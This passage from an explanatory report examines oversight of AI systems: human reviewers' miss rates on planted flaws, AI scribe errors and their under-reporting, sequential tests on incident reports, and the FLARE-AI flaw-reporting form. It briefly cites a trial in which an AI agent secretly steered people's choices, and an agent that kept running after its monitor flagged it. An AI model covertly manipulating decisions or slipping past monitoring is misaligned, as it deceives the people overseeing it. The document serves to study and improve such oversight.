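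- The *time to review and patch* runs from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a fix.

They want companies to give these figures to the government, publish them in safety reports, or both, and to have outsiders check them. Apollo Research has already tested AI monitors at both companies with planted failures. According to the report, nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

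One weakness of the miss rate is that its inventors count a flaw as detected once an AI monitor flags it, even if no person looks at the flag. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws, its monitors flag 90, and reviewers notice three of the others. The miss rate is 7%. But if only 30 of the 90 flags reach a person, and that person recognises 24 as serious, then people have identified only 27 of the 100 flaws. Because a flag alone may not stop anything, a company should also publish the number of flaws that people identified.

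The time measure covers part of this gap. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The agent kept running for another two and a half hours after the review began, which was nearly 90% of the total delay. An average "time to review" alone would have made the response look excellent, so companies need to report each stage separately.

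A sudden rise in flags could also overwhelm the reviewers. At 50 cases a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, but it is unclear whether they could keep up. The report suggests that governments could treat a lengthening delay as a warning that a company's reviewers are under strain.

Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test for major decisions, such as whether to release a model. The company would give its decision-makers some deliberately flawed AI proposals and count how many they reject. Their report cites a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting. It does not include how often they would have chosen that option anyway, so the agent may have changed fewer than 86% of the choices.

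Experience with TIP suggests that reviewers may be unusually careful when they suspect a test, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that test results would probably overstate how often reviewers catch real flaws. A company that must publish its miss rate also has a reason to plant easy flaws. British airports have to use image sets that the Department for Transport has approved. AI companies could likewise get their planted flaws from an outside body, which would also make their miss rates easier to compare.

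### Other signs that review is working

Planted errors take effort to prepare, and an organisation can look at other evidence between tests. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, July 2026), a perspective piece without new data, calls it "fictional human oversight" when reviewers are formally in charge but lack the practical means to judge independently. The paper recommends several measures for detecting this problem, each of which can mislead a manager who relies on it alone.

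| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override quality | Whether reviewers' corrections are right | It leaves out errors that nobody corrected |
| Escalation rate | Whether reviewers pass on cases they cannot settle | A fall may mean fewer doubtful cases or busier reviewers |
| Near-miss reports | Whether staff notice and report errors that caused no harm | A rise may mean more errors or more willingness to report |
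| Review time per case | Whether reviewers have time to read the evidence | A slow review may only mean an interruption |
| Planted errors caught | Whether reviewers find errors that are certainly there | Easy or recognisable errors inflate the score |

Kasneci and Kasneci would also check afterwards whether reviewers had been able to change outcomes. A reviewer might spot every error and still have no effect if managers ignore her.

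The override rate, the share of AI outputs that people change, is probably the easiest figure to collect. A low rate proves nothing by itself, as Kasneci and Kasneci point out. The Spanish police officers' 95% agreement with VioGén proved nothing by itself for the same reason. A high rate isn't reassuring either if reviewers are replacing good advice with bad.

Suppose two hospital departments each review 1,000 AI outputs and override ten, all of them correctly. The AI made 12 errors in the first department and 100 in the second, so reviewers missed two errors in the first and 90 in the second. Both departments have an override rate of 1% and perfect override quality, so the hospital could not tell them apart from their override logs. If it planted 50 errors of similar difficulty in each, the first department would catch about 42 and the second about five.

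## Hospital staff reports on AI tools: how many flags reveal a fault

A hospital that doesn't plant errors depends on its staff to report the real ones. AI scribes show how well this reporting works. They listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the doctor is supposed to correct and sign. In a survey of 598 British general practitioners described in Medical Economics (2026), 40% were using one.

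Lee (2026) warned in *AI in Clinical Practice* that a scribe's error can outlast the visit, because software that later summarises the patient's record treats the error as confirmed history. At the same workshop, Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, described a patient who was having serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. They decided to stop the drug, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

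### What doctors reported about one scribe

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which Yazdany also worked on, examines the comments that doctors send about such errors. It covers 50,123 consultations by 470 physicians in a large US hospital system between June 2024 and October 2025. All the physicians used a scribe made by Abridge, whose app let them comment on each note.

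The physicians left 467 comments, fewer than one for every hundred consultations. Only 55 of the 470 physicians wrote any, and one wrote 151, almost a third of the total. The researchers used software that groups texts by similarity, set aside 77 comments unrelated to safety, and sorted the other 390 by subject.

| Subject | Comments | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 72 | Wrong drug names or doses, vague instructions for tapering a drug |
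| Sleep medicine | 67 | Missing symptoms, missing phone number for a sleep centre |
| Wording and references to patients | 61 | Misspelt names, wrong pronouns |
| Discussions with the patient | 59 | Risks and benefits of surgery left out |
| History, assessment and plan | 60 | Missing or invented diagnoses |
| Who said what | 37 | A relative's statement attributed to the patient |
| Formatting | 34 | Examination findings in the wrong section |

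The comments in the second row seem to come largely from one sleep specialist who wrote a great many, so the row doesn't mean that the scribe is especially bad at sleep medicine. The sleep group remained even when the researchers kept at most ten comments per physician.

The study also cannot show how often the scribe makes mistakes, because nobody compared the notes with what people had said in the room, and physicians may correct errors without telling anyone. In a separate survey of 279 physicians, most of whom used other companies' scribes, some praised the notes as accurate and others described invented diagnoses and incorrect vaccination records. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the comments as signals that safety problems exist, and leave open how common they are.

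### Where a report can go

A comment left in an app may never reach anyone outside the hospital. The official reporting channels in the United States and the United Kingdom are older than AI scribes, and they mostly sort events by the harm caused or the type of product involved.

Some US states require hospitals to report certain serious events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), a memo from the inspector general of the federal health department, counted 26 states, plus the District of Columbia, with mandatory reporting systems in October 2018. Most of these systems cover a narrow set of events, such as those that cause death or permanent harm. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, also requires hospitals to report certain infections. Hospitals can share information with patient safety organisations, and a 2005 law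 protects what they share.

The Food and Drug Administration requires a hospital that learns a medical device may have contributed to a patient's death to tell both the agency and the manufacturer within ten working days. Hospitals normally report a serious injury only to the manufacturer. Reporting a malfunction that hurt nobody is voluntary, so they have no duty to report a wrong dose that the doctor corrected in time. Dai, Huang and colleagues also point out that it is unclear whether American regulators would count an AI scribe as a medical device.

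In England, NHS staff record incidents in their hospital's own system, which passes them to a national service called Learn from Patient Safety Events. Like aviation's confidential system, the service accepts reports of near misses. Staff and patients can also report a faulty device, including software, to the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, through its Yellow Card scheme. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes, a product that uses generative AI to summarise consultations is likely to be a medical device. An English doctor with a complaint about a scribe therefore has a clearer official route than an American doctor, but she still has to decide whether an error she has already corrected is worth reporting.

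### How 100 errors become two reports

Reports can disappear at several points along the way. The rates in this illustration are hypothetical.

| Step | Assumed rate | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| The scribe drafts notes | | 10,000 |
| A note contains a serious error | 1% | 100 |
| The doctor notices it | 40% | 40 |
| The doctor reports it | 10% | 4 |
| Triage forwards the report | 50% | 2 |

If 10,000 notes contain 100 serious errors, and each error has a 2% chance of reaching the reviewers, they will receive two reports on average. Reviewers who took two in 10,000 as the error rate would underestimate it by a factor of fifty. There is also a 13% chance that they receive no reports at all. At a clinic that produces 1,000 notes with ten serious errors, that chance is 82%.

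The 60 errors that nobody noticed are the most dangerous, because they stay in the patients' records and no reporting system can find them. The 36 that doctors noticed but didn't report are less worrying for those patients, since the doctors presumably fixed the notes. A hospital could find many of these 36 by comparing the scribe's drafts with the signed versions.

The rates multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles the number of reports that arrive. In this example, the reporting rate has the most room to improve because it starts at only 10%. Obstacles to reporting include lack of time and, especially for nurses, fear of retaliation.

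Reports lost at triage are easy to overlook, and both software and people can filter out too many. When Dai, Huang and colleagues first ran their grouping software on all 467 comments, it put 148 in a leftover category for noise, although many of these clearly concerned safety. *AI-Based Patient Safety Incident Reporting System for Nurses (SAFE-Nurse)*, a 2026 study, describes a system in which head nurses can revise or reject a nurse's report before quality staff make the final check. A head nurse knows the ward well enough to spot a mistaken report but may also be responsible for whatever went wrong there.

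Checking notes at random avoids most of these losses. If 1% of notes contain a serious error, a careful reader of 300 random notes would expect to find three, more than the reporting system would reveal in 10,000. The medical group in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* asked its clinicians to audit random samples of their own notes, and they occasionally found invented statements and omissions. But a clinician who overlooked an omission when signing a note may well overlook it again, so a second reader with a recording of the consultation would be a better auditor.

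### What reports miss when researchers check the records

To judge whether a loss of 98% is realistic, researchers can estimate the loss for hospital care in general by searching patients' records for harmful events and checking which ones staff had reported.

Hospital staff report only a small share of adverse events. In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (2011), health professionals had reported 2% of the adverse events that reviewers found. It cites a study by Sari and co-authors in which a hospital's routine reporting system picked up 5% of harmful incidents. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* summarises a 2016 review by Hibbert and co-authors, which found that reporting captures about 4% of the adverse events reviewers find when they search records for warning signs such as an abnormal blood test. HHS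 OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated the share at 14% for American hospitals in 2012. Staff had not thought of most of the unreported events as something they should report.

The most recent national figures for the United States look much better. They come from *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a July 2025 report by the HHS Office of Inspector General. Its staff asked hospitals about 266 harm events from a sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals had captured 94 of the events (35%) and missed 49%, and for the other 16% it was unclear.

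However, the 35% counts events that hospitals found through any surveillance system, whereas the 14% covers incident reporting alone. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). Much of the apparent progress since 2012 may therefore come from hospitals looking for harm themselves instead of waiting for staff to report it. The systems were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones.

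Captured events also seldom led to changes. HHS OIG had enough information to tell what happened after 48 of them. Hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements such as training or closer monitoring. Hospitals should have reported 15 of the 94 captured events to Medicare or a state, but HHS OIG found that they had reported five.

Reports and record reviews also identify mostly different patients. In the 2011 comparison, 441 patients had an adverse event in their records and 348 had a complaint, claim or incident report, but only 16 were in both groups. The other 332 patients in the second group had still experienced something that they or the staff considered worth reporting. A hospital that replaced reports with record reviews would miss those cases.

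None of these studies is about AI, and AI scribes create a new problem for record reviewers because the error is in the record itself. A reviewer who reads "Continue tacrolimus" will assume that the doctor wanted the patient to continue it. To find the error, the reviewer needs a recording of the consultation or the memory of someone who was there. A doctor's report is therefore more valuable for detecting a scribe's error than for detecting, say, an infection, which leaves laboratory results.

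### From single complaints to a pattern

Some faults become visible only across many reports. If an AI scribe leaves a symptom out of one note, that could be a fluke, but thirty such notes might show that it has trouble with a particular kind of patient.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way of organising reports to find faults like this. Its first author, Jessica Dai, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is also the first author of the scribe study, which the paper uses as an example. In *aggregated individual reporting*, people describe their own experiences with one system, an administrator combines the reports as they arrive, and certain results lead to action. The paper compares the scribe example with VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects.

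| | Vaccines (VAERS) | AI scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Two federal health agencies | The hospital system |
| A report contains | The vaccine, the side effect, the patient's demographic details | A comment, the scribe's text, the doctor's edits |
| Result that calls for action | A side effect is more frequent than expected | The scribe keeps making a clinically important error, such as with drugs taken on a schedule |
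| Action | Further research, a public notice | Feedback to the company, guidance for doctors |

This differs from a complaints desk because it requires action. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau built its complaints process to settle individual cases. It passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted from them.

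The response to a result also depends on who runs the process. The company that makes an AI scribe can fix the software but may prefer to ignore an embarrassing result. A hospital cannot change the software, but it can change how its doctors use it and has some influence as a paying customer. An outside group has none of these powers and must rely on publicity or the courts.

### Twelve reports out of thirty

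Suppose a hospital suspects that its scribe does worse when an interpreter is present. The suspicion is plausible because physicians in the scribe study mentioned this problem. Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, argue more generally that scribe errors disproportionately affect some patients, including people with speech disorders or psychiatric illnesses.

To test this, the hospital needs a *reference population*, here all the consultations in which doctors used the scribe. The appointment system shows that 20% of these consultations involved an interpreter. If the scribe's errors and the doctors' reports were spread evenly, about six of the first 30 reports should concern consultations with an interpreter, but 12 do.

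Twelve is twice the expected number, but small samples vary a lot. The probability of 12 or more comes from the binomial distribution, which describes how many of 30 independent events will fall into a category that has a 20% chance each time:

P(12 or more) = Σ C(30, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(30 − k), for k from 12 to 30

This comes to 0.0095, or about 1%, so chance alone is a poor explanation. But the calculation assumes that the reports are independent, and a single doctor could make that assumption false. If eight of the 12 came from one doctor who works mostly with interpreters and comments on everything, the pattern might reflect that doctor's caseload and reporting habits, as with the sleep specialist.

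### Why checking after every report changes the odds

The 1% figure is correct only if the hospital decided beforehand to look once, after exactly 30 reports. A safety officer is more likely to look each time a report arrives, and each look is another chance to mistake a coincidence for a pattern. With the usual 5% threshold, the risk of at least one false alarm grows to almost 20% by the tenth evenly spaced check. If she keeps checking indefinitely, a false alarm is certain. Watching several patient groups at once increases the risk further.

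A *sequential test* keeps the total risk below a chosen limit however often she looks. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, adapt such tests to incident reports. For each group, they ask whether

μ > β × μ₀

where μ₀ is the group's share of the reference population and μ is its long-run share of the reports. The administrator chooses β, the degree of over-representation that she is prepared to tolerate.

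One version of the test works like a series of bets. The safety officer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the group's share is above the limit. After each report, she multiplies her stake by

1 + λ(x − βμ₀)

where x is 1 if the report concerns the group and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the bet, λ, is between 0 and 1, and she has to fix it before she sees the report. If the group's share is within the limit, the bet is at best fair, so her stake will not grow on average. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville then guarantees that the chance of the stake *ever* reaching 20 is at most one in 20. She can look after every report and raise the alarm as soon as the stake gets there, and her overall risk of a false alarm is still no more than 5%.

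For the interpreter consultations, take β = 1 and λ = 1. A report about one of them multiplies the stake by 1.8, and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. After 12 of the first kind and 18 of the second, the stake is

1.8¹² × 0.8¹⁸ ≈ 20.8

which is just enough. The evidence looks weaker than it did in the one-off calculation, where the probability was 1%, and that is the price of being free to look at any time.

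If the hospital were watching ten patient groups, it would have to raise the threshold tenfold, to 200, to keep the same overall risk. Thirty reports would no longer be enough, but if 40% of reports continued to concern interpreter consultations, the stake would pass 200 after about 53 reports. The method in the paper also adjusts λ as reports come in, so the administrator doesn't have to guess a good value at the start.

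### The test on vaccine reports

Dai, Gradu and colleagues ran their tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Doctors now know that the risk is higher for young men, but at first they had only scattered case reports. The researchers divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex, estimated each group's share from official vaccination data, and entered the reports in the order they arrived in 2021. They allowed a 10% overall risk of a false alarm.

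| β | Men aged 18–29 flagged after | Boys aged 12–17 flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| 2.5 | 69 reports (28 March) | 259 reports (11 May) |
| 3.0 | 80 reports (5 April) | 302 reports (15 May) |

These results are for the betting version. The delay for the boys is understandable because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May. A few dozen reports were enough to identify young men, even though VAERS relies heavily on voluntary reports. This is encouraging for a hospital that receives reports of only a fraction of its cases.

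The researchers already knew that myocarditis was the side effect to look for. In early 2021, somebody would have had to choose it from all the complaints in the database, perhaps because of the first case reports. The difference between groups was also very large. A scribe that makes 30% more errors with interpreters would be much harder to catch.

### When some groups report more readily

The main objection is that a group may be over-represented only because it reports more readily. Doctors who work with interpreters may read their notes more carefully because they expect problems. If they report at 1.5 times the average rate, their consultations would account for 30% of reports even if the scribe worked equally well for everyone. Twelve or more of 30 reports would then come from their consultations by chance about 16% of the time, so that count would be no reason for alarm.

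Dai and colleagues reply that the administrator doesn't need to know each group's reporting rate, only a limit on how far it can differ from the average. Let b be the most that a group could over-report, compared with the whole population, for the same number of harmful events. If the test shows that the group is over-represented by a factor of at least β, then

relative risk ≥ β / b

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. In their example, no group over-reports by more than 25% and the test finds over-representation of at least 1.75, so the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. The hospital could tolerate more doubt about its doctors by setting a higher β, at the cost of waiting for more reports.

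The researchers examined how this works when reporting is uneven, using data on 183,000 people whom three large American lenders refused a mortgage in 2019. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy level of debt. No reporting system existed, so they simulated one with three patterns of reporting behaviour. The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test raised its first alarm, and how the flagged group's true rate of harm compared with the average.

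| Who reports | β = 1.2 | β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 reports, 1.70 times | 16,425 reports, 1.98 times |
| Everyone who was refused | 519 reports, 1.65 times | 9,977 reports, 1.89 times |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 reports, 1.65 times | 4,629 reports, 1.76 times |

The test was fairly reliable. Even when most reports came from people whom the lender may have had good reason to refuse, the groups the test flagged had, on average, suffered more unjustified refusals. A quicker, approximate version was less reliable. At β = 1.6, with applicants in poor financial health reporting most, the first group it flagged had an average rate of harm only 1.05 times that of the population, which is practically a false alarm.

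However, raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 to be more cautious multiplied the number of reports needed by between 11 and 26. At the pace of the scribe study, which collected 467 comments in 16 months, a hospital would need about 47 years to collect 16,425. Mortgage lending was a hard case because it had 115 groups, many of them small, so a hospital that watched a few large groups should need far fewer reports. But if it assumed the worst about its doctors' reporting habits, it probably wouldn't get an answer while it was still using the same scribe.

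The reply also leaves the administrator to choose b, which she cannot work out from the reports. Even then, b only protects against groups that report too much, and the test raises no flag when doctors report too little. A doctor who struggles to understand a patient with a speech disorder may not realise that the scribe has misunderstood the patient too, so doctors could file the fewest reports about the patients most at risk. Dai, Raji and colleagues accept that reports are flawed data and suggest gathering other information to find out who reports and why.

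For the scribe, the best source of such information is a random audit. Once the test has flagged interpreter consultations, the hospital can compare random samples of notes from those consultations and from others with the recordings. The result doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. Serious errors are rare, so auditors may have to read a thousand or more notes from each group, or count smaller errors as well. In the meantime, the hospital can tell doctors to check drug names and doses with particular care whenever they work with an interpreter. The hospital also has to tell the company that makes the scribe what it learns.

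## FLARE-AI: sending a user's report to the developer

A workplace can stop using a faulty AI tool, but usually only the tool's developer can repair it. It isn't always obvious which company that is.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an AI assistant for an antibiotic dose for a 12 kg child. The hospital's reference book gives 30 mg per kilogram per day, split into three doses, or 120 mg three times a day. The assistant recommends 360 mg three times a day because it has mistaken the daily total for a single dose. The pharmacist corrects the order before the child receives anything, and the hospital tells staff not to use the assistant for children's doses. But other hospitals still use it. A small firm sells the assistant, which runs on a general-purpose model from a large AI developer, so other products built on that model may make the same mistake.

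Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a central body that would pass standardised reports to everyone affected, because a flaw in one AI system is often present in similar ones. Some of the same researchers have since built FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), an open-source web form for reporting a flaw to several organisations at once. They define a flaw as anything that lets a system violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, so the wrong dose counts even if nobody has been harmed.

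### Five problems with existing channels

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations before settling on a design for FLARE-AI. They found five recurring problems.

Users often don't know where to send a report. Many AI researchers had not heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, so a pharmacist is even less likely to know about them. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.

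The systems also differ in what they accept. This selection shows seven of them as they were when the researchers examined them between July 2025 and January 2026.

| Reporting system | Accepts | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 |
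| OpenAI, content reports | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS, on attacks against AI | Incidents | 15 | 53 |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 7 | 19 |

The pharmacist's case fits few of these. It is not a vulnerability in the usual security sense of a weakness that an attacker could exploit, and it is not yet an incident because she caught it. She might be able to report it through OpenAI's content form if the model is OpenAI's. The AI Incident Database would accept her report but cannot fix the problem.

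The third problem is that the forms collect too little information. Developers told the researchers they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location. Most forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. That is not enough for a product like Claude, which comes in several versions and modes and also runs inside other companies' software.

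Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so the reporter has to contact each company separately. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

The last problem is that some evidence is illegal to possess. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, a worker who attaches the image to a report may commit an offence. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this in its reporting process, although Google had a separate channel for illegal content.

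### Filling in the form

FLARE-AI has eight steps, starting with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The pharmacist answers no to all three questions, so she files a *hazard* report, which covers conditions that could lead to harm. The form therefore skips its questions about attackers. If the child had been injured, she would have answered yes to the first question and filed an incident report. If a reporter answers yes to the third question, the form blocks the submission and shows which authorities to contact.

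She then identifies the system and can add her contact details. She selects the kinds of harm the flaw could cause and describes what happened. She states separately how severe the harm is for an individual and for society, since a small error can matter a great deal if millions of people encounter it. Only six fields are compulsory, but she can fill in up to 30.

A minimal report could leave the developer unable to find the fault, so the pharmacist should cover at least the following.

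| Information | What she could write |
|---|---|
| Version | The assistant's name and version, the time, and the hospital software she opened it from; underlying model unknown |
| Input | The exact question, including the drug and the child's weight |
| Output | The exact answer (360 mg three times a day), with the correct dose (120 mg) and its source |
| Harm | None so far, but a child could receive three times the intended amount |
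| Reproducibility | The same error in six of ten attempts with invented children |

She includes the correct dose because an engineer may not recognise 360 mg as an overdose. The repeated attempts matter because a language model can give different answers to the same question, so an engineer who tries it once may see nothing wrong.

Ten attempts give only a rough error rate, since six errors are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. But she can also use ten attempts to check a repair. If the model still made the error 60% of the time, the chance of ten correct answers in a row would be 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. A rarer fault needs more attempts, because a model that errs 5% of the time would still give ten correct answers in a row 60% of the time.

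### What patient confidentiality rules out

The pharmacist can also use invented children to show what went wrong without sending anyone's medical record, as long as the invented cases reproduce the fault. If the assistant goes wrong only when it reads a particular child's kidney results and list of other medicines, a simplified example may leave out the cause.

The form has an optional field for a session identifier, which a developer can use to find the original conversation in its logs. The identifier would help with a fault that is hard to reproduce, but the conversation may contain the child's details. The hospital should therefore give the identifier only to a company that already has permission to handle its patients' data.

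Longpre and colleagues describe a design with some technical protections, which scans free text for personal information and gives incident databases less detail than developers receive. A scan can catch a name, but a report that mentions a rare disease and a small town may still identify a child.

Child-safety experts suggested a better way to handle illegal images, which is to send the evidence to the proper authority and a version of the report without it to FLARE-AI. A hospital could handle patient records similarly, sending the full case to the assistant's supplier under their existing contract and only the invented example through the shared form.

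### Choosing the recipients

At the end, FLARE-AI produces a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so that other organisations' software can recognise it. The pharmacist can download the file without sending it to anyone. If she wants to send it, the form suggests developers, security bodies and databases based on her answers, and she chooses which to include.

The form lets her mark the model as "unknown", but then it can't use the model's name to identify the developer and suggest where to send the report. Either way, she should first send it to the firm that sells the assistant, because the fault may lie in the firm's dosing tables or instructions instead of the underlying model. FLARE-AI focuses on general-purpose AI and may not list a small medical supplier, so she may have to email the file herself.

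By default, FLARE-AI keeps no central copy of the reports. This protects reporters and avoids creating a store of unrepaired flaws that attackers could steal. However, it leaves recipients to look for patterns across reports, and no central record shows which reports have gone unanswered. The design lets recipients send status updates to reporters but doesn't require them to.

### How the researchers tested it

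The 49 experts saw early prototypes between June and August 2025. Some of the security researchers among them also used a prototype to report real flaws they had found earlier. They found some terms ambiguous, and they had no way to explain the files they uploaded or to say that they didn't know which model was involved. Longpre and colleagues fixed these problems.

These sessions were a reasonable way to improve the form, but they provide little evidence about how well it works. The researchers leave it to future work to measure whether the form increases reporting, speeds up triage or improves coordination. They also have no evidence that its reports lead to faster repairs. The closest evidence they cite is a 2010 study by Arora and co-authors, which found that disclosing vulnerabilities led software companies to release patches sooner. A dosing error in a model's answers may be harder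 to repair than an ordinary software bug, because the developer has to check that the error is gone across many different questions.

Longpre and colleagues did not test the form on frontline workers. The experts came from AI companies, universities, security organisations, incident databases and policy groups, and none represented a hospital, an airline or a trade union. Longpre and colleagues say the revised form is easier for everyday users, but security researchers are used to identifying software versions and writing steps to reproduce a fault. A pharmacist with prescriptions waiting may not be, and may give up partway through.

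A trial could settle much of this. Researchers could show pharmacists a known dosing fault, have half of them report it through FLARE-AI and half through their hospital's usual form, and count how many complete the report. Engineers could then try to reproduce the fault from each report. To find out whether FLARE-AI leads to faster repairs, the researchers would also have to follow real reports until a developer fixed the fault or declined to.

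### Adoption since the launch

FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when the researchers released it on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues wrote that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, although users could select many more on the form. For the rest, FLARE-AI produced a list of recipients and a file to download.

One of FLARE-AI's connections is to VINCE, the platform that Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center uses to handle software vulnerabilities, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The center's experts review each report from FLARE-AI and contact the affected companies if they think it warrants action. A report could therefore reach companies that the reporter has never heard of. The university does not say how many reports have arrived or led to a fix.

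It is also unclear how well a security team would handle the pharmacist's report. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses "security vulnerability" in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* only for problems that malicious people could exploit and that have a specific, feasible fix. The policy puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category, which would include a wrong dose.

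Congress is considering an official counterpart to FLARE-AI. Under H.R. 9333, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set up a voluntary reporting programme and a national database of AI flaws. The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 in June 2026, but it has not become law. An earlier version cleared the same committee in September 2024 (CyberScoop, 2024). The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw in almost the same words as FLARE-AI and would have NIST consider machine-readable formats. It would not require developers to repair flaws.

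### One shared form or separate channels

A shared form is most useful when the same fault appears in more than one industry. The model that confused a daily total with a single dose might make the same mistake when a factory safety officer asks how much solvent a worker can safely inhale. A medical regulator and a workplace inspector would probably never hear about each other's cases. The model's developer could connect the two, but only if it received a detailed enough report of each.

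Anyone can use such a form, including people with trivial complaints and people with software that writes reports for them. In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says that a flood of reports, many of them minor, is one of the main challenges for such schemes. Machine-generated reports are already overloading security teams at software companies, according to *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026). Security researchers who tried FLARE-AI suggested software that groups near-identical reports, which would reduce duplicates but would not identify the serious ones.

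The number of shared platforms can also grow. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation presented SAFE, the framework for incidents involving AI agents, as a global platform for the whole industry (Antipov, 2026, *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*). If such platforms don't exchange reports, users will again have to choose between forms or fill in several.

A reporting channel for one industry can have staff who understand the work, as NASA's does for aviation. Some regulators can also demand information, set deadlines or take a product off the market. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities and incidents from 11 September 2026. A company that receives a FLARE-AI report has no comparable duty to act on it.

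Longpre and colleagues accept this limit and describe FLARE-AI as a tool for coordination, not for compliance with reporting laws. It does not prepare submissions for particular regulators. A hospital that must report a death would still have to use the official channel, and a manager who assumed the shared form was enough could miss a legal deadline.

The two approaches can work together if they share a format. FLARE-AI can already convert its reports into the format the CERT Coordination Center uses. FLARE-AI's code is open, so a medical regulator could have a similar conversion built. The pharmacist would then describe the fault only once. The regulator could require the supplier to respond, while the model's developer checked whether other products had the same fault. The regulator would need staff to read the reports, and the supplier would have to tell the regulator which model the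 assistant uses.
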